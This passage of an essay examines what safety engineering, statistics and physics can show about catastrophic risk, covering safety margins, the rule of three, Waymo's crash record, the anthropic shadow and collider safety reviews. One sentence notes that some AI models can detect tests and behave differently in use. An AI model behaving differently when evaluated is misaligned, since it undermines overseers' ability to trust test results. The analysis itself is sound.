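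Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of containing it. A builder who uses fireproof materials does not have to keep flammable ones cool, or know every way the cooling could fail. Nancy Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, gives an example from hospitals, where staff can mistakenly connect a tube for medicine to one meant for oxygen or food. Connectors of different shapes cost more than a universal connector, but they make the mistake impossible, while rules and training only make it rarer.

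Engineers also leave a margin of strength. With a safety factor of 2, a bridge that will never carry more than 100 tonnes must be able to hold 200. One reason they don't rely on a calculated probability of collapse instead is that test data seldom show how likely extreme values are. Suppose a material has an average strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The chance that a piece is weaker than 80 is about 15% under either of two standard statistical curves, the gamma and the lognormal, and a few dozen tests could not show which curve is right. Yet the chance that a piece is weaker than 40 is about 1 in 21,000 under the gamma curve and 1 in 340,000 under the lognormal. The margin also covers unknown ways of failing, errors in the theory and human mistakes. Hansson doubts that a calculation could ever correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

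Some machines are designed to fail into a safe state. A train with a dead man's handle stops when the driver lets go, whether he has fallen asleep, fainted or died, so the designer does not have to foresee every cause. This works only if a safe state exists. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and nobody can switch off an organism that is already spreading in the wild.

Finally, engineers put several independent barriers between a hazard and the people it could harm. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. If the copper fails for an unforeseen reason, the clay and rock may still contain the waste. The Titanic had sixteen watertight compartments and could stay afloat with four of them flooded. People believed it could not sink, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

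Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who designs a ship that seems unsinkable. The calculated probability of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should include them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. The same reasoning could support a second set of lifeboats in case the first is faulty. Hansson's argument gives no rule for when to stop, and money spent on unnecessary lifeboats cannot save lives elsewhere. But his argument explains why an engineer should not rely on a calculation to justify removing the last safeguard, since a single mistake could then kill everyone on board.

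Extra barriers add little safety if one event can disable them all. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami it caused disabled most of the backup generators.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that a component cannot be safe on its own. Firing a gun away from yourself in an empty desert is safe, but firing it in a crowded shopping centre is not, even though the gun is equally reliable in both places. In her view, safety is an emergent property, which means it arises from how the parts of a system interact with each other and their surroundings. A hospital laboratory may analyse a blood sample correctly, and a doctor may respond sensibly to the result on her screen, but the patient can still come to harm if the electronic record shows the wrong result. Testing the laboratory and the doctor separately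 would not reveal the problem.

She defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses, and lets the system's stakeholders decide which losses are unacceptable. Her definition gives little weight to probability, partly because she distrusts probability estimates for complex systems. Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II and Safety III*, objects that this debate has paid too little attention to risk, which people need to consider when judging the competing approaches. A hospital can remove a hazard without knowing its probability, but if a limited budget forces it to choose which hazard to deal with first, it needs at least a rough idea of how likely each one is to hurt someone.

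The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel finds it paradoxical that people measure safety by counting the times it was absent. He calls the usual approach Safety-I, which aims for as few adverse outcomes as possible. His alternative, Safety-II, defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as much as possible goes right. Its followers study how people adapt in ordinary work as well as how they occasionally fail. This approach may seem attractive for a technology whose first serious failure would kill everyone, because its safety could not be measured by counting such failures.

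Leveson replies that more success does not necessarily mean less harm. A chemical plant can meet its production quota every day while releasing more and more poison into a river. Hollnagel could answer that he counts only acceptable outcomes as successes, and that a poisoned river is not acceptable. He would then need to know which outcomes are unacceptable and what could lead to them, which is what safety engineers already study when they look for hazards.

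### Safe for whom, and against what?

A road can become safer for one group and more dangerous for another. Steel cables along its edge stop cars from running off and save lives overall, but a motorcyclist who hits a cable may be hurt more badly than if he had left the road. Calling the road safe hides this difference, so people who call something safe have to specify for whom. A technology that could cause human extinction puts everyone at risk, including people who have never used it or heard of it.

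A safety claim must also cover what people will do with the technology. Bridge designers are traditionally held responsible if a bridge collapses, but Hansson notes that people also climb bridges, dive from them and throw things at the ships below. Users may also cancel out a safety improvement, for example by driving faster when their cars have better brakes. Designers cannot foresee every misuse, but they can often prevent problems that users would find almost impossible to solve later. If other people can copy or steal a technology, a safety claim that covers only its intended use leaves out much of the danger.

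Calling a technology safe also requires deciding which harms count. Peter Ladkin points out that Leveson's older definition of safety, "freedom from accidents or losses", is empty until someone specifies the losses. Suppose that flying between two cities looks safer than driving, but that many of the fatal car crashes were suicides. A traveller who doesn't want to die would exclude the suicides and might then find driving safer, while someone trying to prevent suicides would count them.

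Finally, a claim of safety should state the knowledge behind it, as engineers do when they set out their evidence in a safety case. There is no standard way to judge whether that knowledge is sufficient. Holloway and Johnson write in *Towards a Comprehensive Consideration of Epistemic Questions in Software System Safety* that the question "How do we know the system is safe?" has no widely accepted general answer, even for software on which lives depend. But stating the grounds for a claim at least shows its limits. The Titanic could float with four compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened more than four. Passengers who were told this limit, rather than that the ship was unsinkable, would have had reason to ask what would happen if a fifth compartment flooded.

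## How much can tests and a clean record show?

People often call a machine safe because it has run for a long time without hurting anyone. Statisticians can calculate how much evidence such a record provides, and it provides little about the risk of very rare disasters.

### The rule of three

Suppose a new type of aircraft has made 300 test flights without a crash. If the flights are independent and each has the same chance p of a crash, the chance of 300 safe flights is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If p is 1 in 1,000, that chance is 74%, so the clean record would be no surprise. If p is 1 in 100, it is only about 5%. By convention, statisticians reject a failure rate "at 95% confidence" if a record this clean would be less than 5% likely at that rate. The 300 flights therefore rule out crash rates above about 1 in 100, but they don't rule out lower ones.

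For n trials, the highest rate that survives this test is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n independent trials without a failure, then, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the record alone cannot show that.

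To show that a failure rate is below a target, you need a number of failure-free trials equal to about three divided by the target. Civil aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to happen less than once in a billion flying hours. Testers would need about 3 billion failure-free hours to show this, or about 340,000 years with a single unit running day and night.

The target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That figure implies about 100 million flying hours, a thirtieth of what the rule of three requires. An airline could therefore fly the whole fleet for those 30 years without an accident and still not have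 shown that the system met its target.

### Why software is especially hard to test

The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached a similar result for software that flies aircraft and controls reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), they considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait 1.1 million years on average to see one copy fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

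Software faults are present from the start rather than caused by wear, and a program fails when an input exposes one. Programmers can remove each fault as they find it, so researchers hoped to measure how quickly a program improves and extrapolate to its final failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. But even if that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and each would take longer to find than the last. Finding the final one would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

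Littlewood and Strigini explain why progress slows. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time.

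Programs that run only occasionally are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program acts once a day and testers can simulate each occasion in a tenth of a second, they could reach the one-in-a-billion level in about 16 months. Flight controls, however, process ten or more inputs every second. A reactor's emergency shutdown system does act rarely. British nuclear guidelines from around 1991 told analysts never to assume that its software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers could support that more modest claim with 30,000 simulated emergencies, provided these resembled real ones.

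Another idea is to have separate teams write their own versions of a program, so that one version can catch another's mistakes. If two versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But some inputs are hard for every team, so when one program mishandles a strange sensor reading, the other is more likely to mishandle it too. Experiments have found that multiple versions improve reliability by much less than independence would imply. Measuring exactly how often they fail together at such low rates would require the same impossible amount of testing.

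### What prior evidence can add

Engineers rarely know nothing about a system before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini therefore prefer a Bayesian treatment, which combines a prior belief about the failure rate with the test results. They first model an observer who treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, that observer should expect the system to survive another t hours with probability

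t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So it has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. The same observer would be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, which is the bound the rule of three gives.

Engineers who start with a stronger belief that a system is reliable can be more confident in it after testing, but most of that confidence then comes from the prior belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a system has been tested for 1,000 hours without a failure. To conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without a failure, engineers must have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

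Tests can show more if the engineers have reason to think that a program may have no faults at all. Suppose they are 90% sure that a very simple program is perfect, and think that otherwise it would fail about once in 1,000 hours. After 5,000 hours without a failure, their doubt falls from 10% to less than 0.1%. But if an imperfect version would fail only once in a million hours, the same test leaves their doubt at almost 10%. Tests are good at ruling out frequent failures, but a technology that could end the world needs to fail extremely rarely or never.

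The prior also needs evidence behind it, which might come from the company's record with earlier products. If all ten earlier products met their targets, an observer who began with no opinion should still give the next one about a 1 in 12 chance of missing. That assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good company record with a long clean test helps, but not dramatically. They advised designing plants and aircraft so that nobody's life depends on software being that reliable.

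### The driverless-car record

Car crashes are common enough to count, so driverless cars show what a safety record can establish. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, starts from the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death (three divided by that rate) to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than the average vehicle. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

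Even cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring such a death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more frequent, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars matched the human rate of reported injuries. They concluded that developers could not show that their cars were safe by test-driving them before selling them.

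Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five American cities, according to its newest figures, which run to the end of June 2026 (Waymo, 2026). That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, but it was not free of deaths. *Data*, an Arizona news report on a year of federal crash records, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. With one death, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles, and each further death raises that distance again. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

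The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. A 95% reduction means about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance alone would hardly ever produce so large a gap.

Waymo counts the crashes that companies must report to the federal road-safety agency, regardless of who was at fault. It compares them with police-reported crashes of ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Because people do not report every crash, Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It acknowledges that this national estimate may not fit its cities, and that it could not adjust for the time of day,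 although crashes are more frequent late at night.

A company's study of its own product needs an outside check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, analysed about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure, and 68% fewer crashes that a person would normally report to the police. IIHS had to judge which crashes those were, and counted only 64. The results also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because they do not publish their mileage.

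The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than all drivers, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles. This suggests that the comparison does not mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking, as critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) claim it does. It is harder to compare Waymo cars with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

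### Assumptions that fail for a new technology

Using a past record to predict safety assumes that future use will resemble past use. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, although the car was not qualified for freeways, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. The car stopped in the right-hand lane, and a driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Millions of safe miles on city streets had given little information about what would happen on a freeway. With a new technology, testers may not even know which conditions matter. Some AI models can also detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

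The system also has to stay the same. Kalra and Paddock's reasoning assumes an unchanged car used in an unchanged way, as Strigini (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Strictly, a software update creates a new system with no record, though in practice the old record is still some evidence if the changes are small. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early comparison over 7.1 million miles, which found that Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, nearly the same as the latest figure. So Waymo's changes in the meantime have probably not made its cars much less safe, but researchers could learn this only by counting crashes on public roads.

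Failures must also be independent. If thousands of cars run the same software, one bad update or cyberattack could make them all dangerous in the same hour, and their combined mileage gives almost no information about that risk. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

Finally, a record of failures needs survivors to keep it. If a machine's first failure would kill everyone, anyone who checks its record will find it clean, however likely that failure was.

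Clean records of this kind are usually short. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If each of the 81 years since then is an independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.7% a year, and at that rate a nuclear war within the next century would be about 98% likely. The true risk may be much lower, but the absence of nuclear war cannot show that it is. Near misses, such as the one aboard the submarine B-59, are more informative than another year without nuclear war, although they are hard to convert into a rate.

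### The anthropic shadow

A clean record may be even weaker evidence if nobody could have survived to see a bad one. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow in a 2010 paper of that name. Scientists estimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars partly from how often these disasters happened in the past. But observers can exist only on planets where no past disaster wiped out their ancestors. The worst disasters will therefore be missing from every observer's history, and estimates based on those histories will be too low.

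Consider two invented theories about asteroids. On one, a large asteroid strikes half of all inhabited planets in a given period. On the other, it strikes only 2%. Either way, nine strikes in ten kill everyone. This is what would happen to 1,000 planets under each theory:

| Outcome | If strikes are common | If strikes are rare |
|---|---|---|
| No strike | 500 | 980 |
| Strike with survivors | 50 | 2 |
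| Strike without survivors | 450 | 18 |

If strikes are common, 550 planets still have inhabitants, and only 50 of those (9%) have been struck. A historian who assumed her own planet was typical would greatly underestimate the true figure of 50%. If every strike were fatal, no historian would find one in her planet's past, however common strikes were.

Suppose you live on a planet with no strike in its past, and you began by thinking the two theories equally likely. Among planets with survivors, 91% have a clean record under the first theory and 99.8% under the second. Your clean record therefore lowers the probability that strikes are common only from 50% to 48%.

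The main objection is that this calculation ignores evidence. Your planet had a 98% chance of a clean record if strikes are rare and a 50% chance if they are common, so the clean record lowers the probability that strikes are common to 34%. The difference between the two methods grows with time. After ten such periods without a strike, the original calculation still gives a 28% probability that strikes are common, while the objectors' calculation gives about 0.1%. An example from the philosopher John Leslie supports the objectors. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and they all miss. He could not have observed anything else, since he would otherwise be dead, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss.

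Defenders of the shadow can reply that there may be a vast number of inhabited planets. Some would have clean records under either theory, and the people on each would call it "our planet". On this view, finding yourself on one of them is unsurprising and is little evidence for which theory is true. The objectors answer that you know something more specific, namely that this particular planet survived.

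The two sides disagree only if the danger is the same everywhere, as it would be if it depended on the laws of nature. Critics found this kind of reasoning from Earth's survival in a safety report on a particle collider. If the danger varies from planet to planet, most surviving planets will be those with low danger, and both sides can agree that survival is good evidence. Combining the table's two groups of 1,000 planets gives 1,480 with clean records, and 500 of those (34%) come from the dangerous group.

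Astronomers can avoid the problem by counting craters on the Moon, which would be there even if nobody on Earth had survived. A machine that nobody has switched on has no such record, but a similar process may already have occurred naturally somewhere else.

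## Can theory show that an experiment will not destroy the world?

Physicists have several times had to argue in advance that an experiment would not destroy the world. They had only calculations for the first atomic bomb, but for two particle colliders they could also point to similar collisions in nature.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, California, the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. The bomb would split heavy nuclei, releasing energy that heated the air around it. If the air became hot enough, its nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release more energy, which would heat the next layer of air, and so on around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would later lead the Los Alamos laboratory that built the bomb, took a train to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project. *Manhattan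 Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air would not ignite. Hans Bethe, the head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that the probability was very low. But when the army exploded the first bomb, in the Trinity test of July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument a year later in a classified report, LA-602. A fire spreads only if the burning region gains energy faster than it loses it. The gain would come from pairs of nitrogen nuclei, which can fuse and break up into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). These fragments share their energy with other nuclei and then with electrons. The hot electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent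 to them. The report found that the loss was greater than the gain at every temperature.

Where they did not know a quantity, they chose a dangerous value. In one version, they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse. Even so, the ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, never fell below about 1.6, and it came that low only above 10 MeV, a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. They also calculated that the reaction would need a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to sustain itself. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of over a thousand tonnes of material, while the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

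The report still left some room for doubt. Its abstract, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, says only that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". The conclusion mentions a "distant probability" that the air might burn in a more complicated way than the calculation allowed for. It calls for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

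In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements, later said that nobody had told them directly why the data mattered. Nitrogen fused less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed, so the margin of safety was larger than they had calculated. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, without igniting the air.

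### Three in a million

The best-known number from this episode probably did not come from a calculation. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in a Sunday newspaper supplement that Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the world was greater than three in a million. She reported that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. LA-602 gives no probability of catastrophe and no result from which anyone could calculate one. After a magazine article repeated Buck's story in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". When Kent asked him about the number in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top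 of his head" and that it was far too large.

Compton may not even have said it. Kent thinks he probably did, because Compton never corrected Buck's article, which made him look willing to gamble with humanity's future. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* is more skeptical, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

Bethe's answer fits the kind of argument LA-602 makes. If the report's physics is right, the air cannot ignite, so the probability of ignition is zero. Any probability above zero must come from the chance that the argument contains a mistake, and nobody at Los Alamos is known to have estimated that chance.

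### Strangelets

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, fires gold nuclei at each other head-on. Before it started, some people feared that it would make a strangelet, a hypothetical object that would contain many strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks that make up ordinary nuclei. Theory cannot settle whether large lumps of this "strange matter" would be more stable than ordinary nuclei.

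Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the danger. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, found that a disaster would require four things: strange matter is stable in bulk, very small lumps of it (strangelets) last long enough to come to rest, the collider can make one, and its stable form has a negative charge. A positive strangelet would surround itself with electrons and stay harmlessly where it landed. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus, then capture electrons until it was negative again, and so keep growing. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe how it could end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius and roughly as heavy as the Earth.

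Jaffe and colleagues considered all four conditions unlikely. Strangelets would be cold and fragile, whereas the collisions are extremely hot, so producing one has been compared to making an ice cube in a furnace. A model of how particles clump together, fitted to earlier experiments, also predicts about one small negative strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions, and RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its planned ten years. But physicists cannot calculate the behaviour of quarks very precisely, so both groups also looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

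### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are nuclei and other particles that fly through space, some of them with far more energy than any accelerator can give them. They have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. The Moon is a better comparison than the Earth because it has no atmosphere, so heavy cosmic rays strike rock that contains iron instead of the light nuclei in air. The simplest version of the argument has four steps:

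1. Over the Moon's lifetime, iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron nuclei in its surface about 2 × 10²² times with at least the energy of RHIC's collisions.
2. If each collision had a probability p of starting a disaster, there should have been about 2 × 10²² × p disasters.
3. The Moon is still there, so p is unlikely to be much more than 1 in 2 × 10²².
4. RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so its total chance of disaster is at most about 1 in 100 billion.

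A collision on the Moon may be less dangerous than one at RHIC, although the second step assumes they are equally dangerous. RHIC's two beams meet at equal speeds from opposite directions, so anything they make can be almost at rest. On the Moon, only the cosmic ray is moving, so the products continue at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet made there would hit many nuclei before it stopped, and would probably break up. Dar and colleagues estimate that strangelets have a fair chance of surviving such collisions only below about a tenth of the speed of light. So cosmic rays could have made dangerous strangelets on the Moon many times without harming it, while the first one made at RHIC could survive and start to grow.

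Dar and colleagues did not expect RHIC to make slow strangelets, but they wanted a limit that would hold even if it did. They therefore looked at natural collisions with slow products, which occasionally happen in space when two cosmic rays with nearly equal energies meet almost head-on. Slow strangelets from these collisions would stay in the surrounding gas. A star like the Sun that formed from this gas would contain 10¹⁶ × p of them on average, where p is now the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet.

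A strangelet would consume its star and release enough energy to look like a supernova. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars and fewer than five supernovae every thousand years. Dar and colleagues argue that strangelets cannot be causing more than half that number, or astronomers would have noticed. Over the 10 billion years that they allow for strangelets to build up, this means

(2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars × 10¹⁶ p) / 10¹⁰ years < 2.5 per 1,000 years

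which gives p < 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the chance of disaster is less than 2 in a billion per year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years. People quote both figures, and they are the same limit for different periods.

Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Kent points out that this is wrong, because a risk limit of 2 in a billion per year allows a high chance of disaster over that time. If the risk were exactly at the limit, the chance would be about 63%.

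The limits vary greatly with the assumptions behind them:

| Evidence | Assumption about strangelets | Highest chance of disaster in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | Iron collisions make them at lower energies than RHIC's | 2 in 100 billion |
| The Moon | Iron collisions make them, but only at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| The Moon | Only nuclei as heavy as gold make them, at RHIC's energy | No useful limit |
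| The stars | They consume a star quickly | 2 in 100 million |
| The stars | They consume a star far more slowly than expected | 2 in a million |
| The stars | They decay before a star can form | No limit |

The figures for the Moon come from Jaffe and colleagues, who allowed for most strangelets breaking up there. The second figure is a million times weaker than the simple four-step calculation suggested. The last row describes a strangelet that lives long enough to come to rest in the walls around RHIC but not for the millions of years a star takes to form. Jaffe and colleagues thought this contrived but could not rule it out by observation. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several other ways the limits could fail, though none weakened the theoretical case against strangelets.

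Jaffe and colleagues eventually relied on that theoretical case. They were more confident about the cosmic-ray limits in their first version. According to Kent, it described a limit as weak as 1 in 5,000 as "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised such remarks, they removed them and said they were not trying to decide how small a risk would be acceptable. Kent adds that, as far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation based on the revised assessment.

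### Vacuum decay and the survivors' view

Some physicists also speculated that empty space might be unstable, like water that has cooled below freezing without turning to ice. If so, a violent enough collision could start a change to a more stable state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

For vacuum decay, the cosmic-ray argument does not depend on how fast the collision's debris moves, since the change would spread regardless. Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already happened close enough, and long enough ago, for their effects to have reached us. Jaffe and colleagues divided RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by this number and put the chance of vacuum decay at less than 2 × 10⁻³⁶. If only nuclei as heavy as gold count, the limit is 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

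Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, objected that this reasoning treats our survival as evidence, even though no one could look back on a disaster that left no observers (an effect called the anthropic shadow). Someone who agrees with John Leslie's prisoner would still count survival as evidence and could keep the original limit, but Tegmark and Bostrom wanted a limit that did not depend on that evidence.

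For strangelets and black holes, physicists could look at objects whose destruction we would have survived. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed, and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old. This check doesn't work for vacuum decay, because the decay would reach us at the same moment as the light showing what it had destroyed.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, fairly late for a habitable planet. If vacuum decay often destroyed whole regions of space, few regions would last long enough to form planets this late, so most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that if a region survived for 1.1 billion years on average, only about one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. They concluded that such disasters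 happen less than about once in a billion years. Assuming that natural causes trigger them at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, they put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion per year.

Over ten years, that is a limit of 1 in 100 billion, more than 10²⁴ times higher than the original limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Almost all of the original limit's apparent certainty came from counting our own survival as evidence of safety.

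In his reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent pointed out that an asteroid or a strangelet can destroy a planet only after it has formed. Planets that formed late therefore have the same chance as early ones of surviving long enough for observers to evolve, so we cannot infer from the Earth's formation date how common such disasters are. Tegmark and Bostrom, who thank Kent for spotting loopholes, need the date only for vacuum decay in their revised paper. Vacuum decay could have ruined our region of space before the Earth existed, so the objection does not apply. Kent's criticism of the factor of a thousand is harder to answer. He says it should be only ten on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review, which would raise the limit to 1 in 10 billion per year.

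### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Not all the safety arguments for RHIC applied to the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin for strangelets would be about 53,000 times smaller at the LHC, because cosmic rays with enough energy are rarer. That puts the upper limit on the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000 per year. They recommended further work, and noted that this limit would be about eleven orders of magnitude lower if iron nuclei were as good as lead at making strangelets.

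Black holes attracted more attention. Jaffe and colleagues estimated, using deliberately generous assumptions, that gravity at RHIC would be about 10²² times too weak to form one. But in some theories, space has extra dimensions and gravity becomes much stronger over very short distances. If they are right, the LHC could make microscopic black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined this possibility in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008).

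Giddings and Mangano began with Stephen Hawking's prediction that black holes give off radiation and shrink. If he is right, any black hole small enough for the LHC to make would vanish almost immediately. But nobody has seen a real black hole do this, so they then asked what would happen if the prediction were wrong.

In that case a black hole might settle inside the Earth and grow. They calculated how quickly it could take in matter under different theories of extra dimensions. In one group of theories, it would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the black hole noticeably affected the Earth.

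That left the theories in which it grows faster. Cosmic rays would make the same black holes when they hit the Earth. Any with an electric charge would slow down and stop inside the Earth, so its survival counts against dangerous charged ones. Neutral ones would move so fast that they would pass straight through, but those made by the LHC might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano answered this problem of slow products with white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars. A white dwarf packs about as much mass as the Sun into a body the size of the Earth, and it is dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. If black holes could consume the Earth before the Sun died, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be very old.

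CERN's review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), relied on this work and reached the same conclusion. A cosmic ray with an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts hits a stationary proton as hard as two of the LHC's protons are designed to hit each other, and the most energetic cosmic rays have about a thousand times as much energy. The review estimated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth have already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. It was not an independent check on Giddings and Mangano, because Mangano was one of its five authors and most of the others also worked at CERN.

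Still, the case for the LHC's safety from black holes was stronger than the cosmic-ray case for RHIC. The calculations of slow growth and the evidence from white dwarfs do not depend on Hawking being right, whereas a single assumption about how strangelets decay removes the limit that Dar and colleagues derived from supernovae. The white dwarf evidence also avoids Tegmark and Bostrom's objection, because people on Earth would be alive to notice if distant white dwarfs were missing. But the LHC arguments share some physics, including the assumption that cosmic-ray collisions would make the same black holes as the LHC, so one mistake could affect more than one of them.

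### Technologies without a natural precedent

Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limits do not generally cover disasters that only certain technologies make possible, such as nuclear war, engineered microbes and nanotechnology. Nuclear war and advanced AI have no natural counterparts whose record anyone could check. New germs have evolved for billions of years, which is some evidence about what ordinary mutation can do, but a laboratory can combine genes that would never have come together in the wild.

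Physicists could judge the Trinity test safe without a natural precedent. They could exaggerate every unknown quantity in their calculation and still get a safe answer, because they knew from nuclear physics the most energy the nitrogen in the air could release and how fast hot air would lose it. Biologists have no comparable law that limits how far an engineered virus could spread or how many people it could kill, and computer scientists have none that limits what an advanced AI system could do.

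## How far can a tiny calculated probability be trusted?

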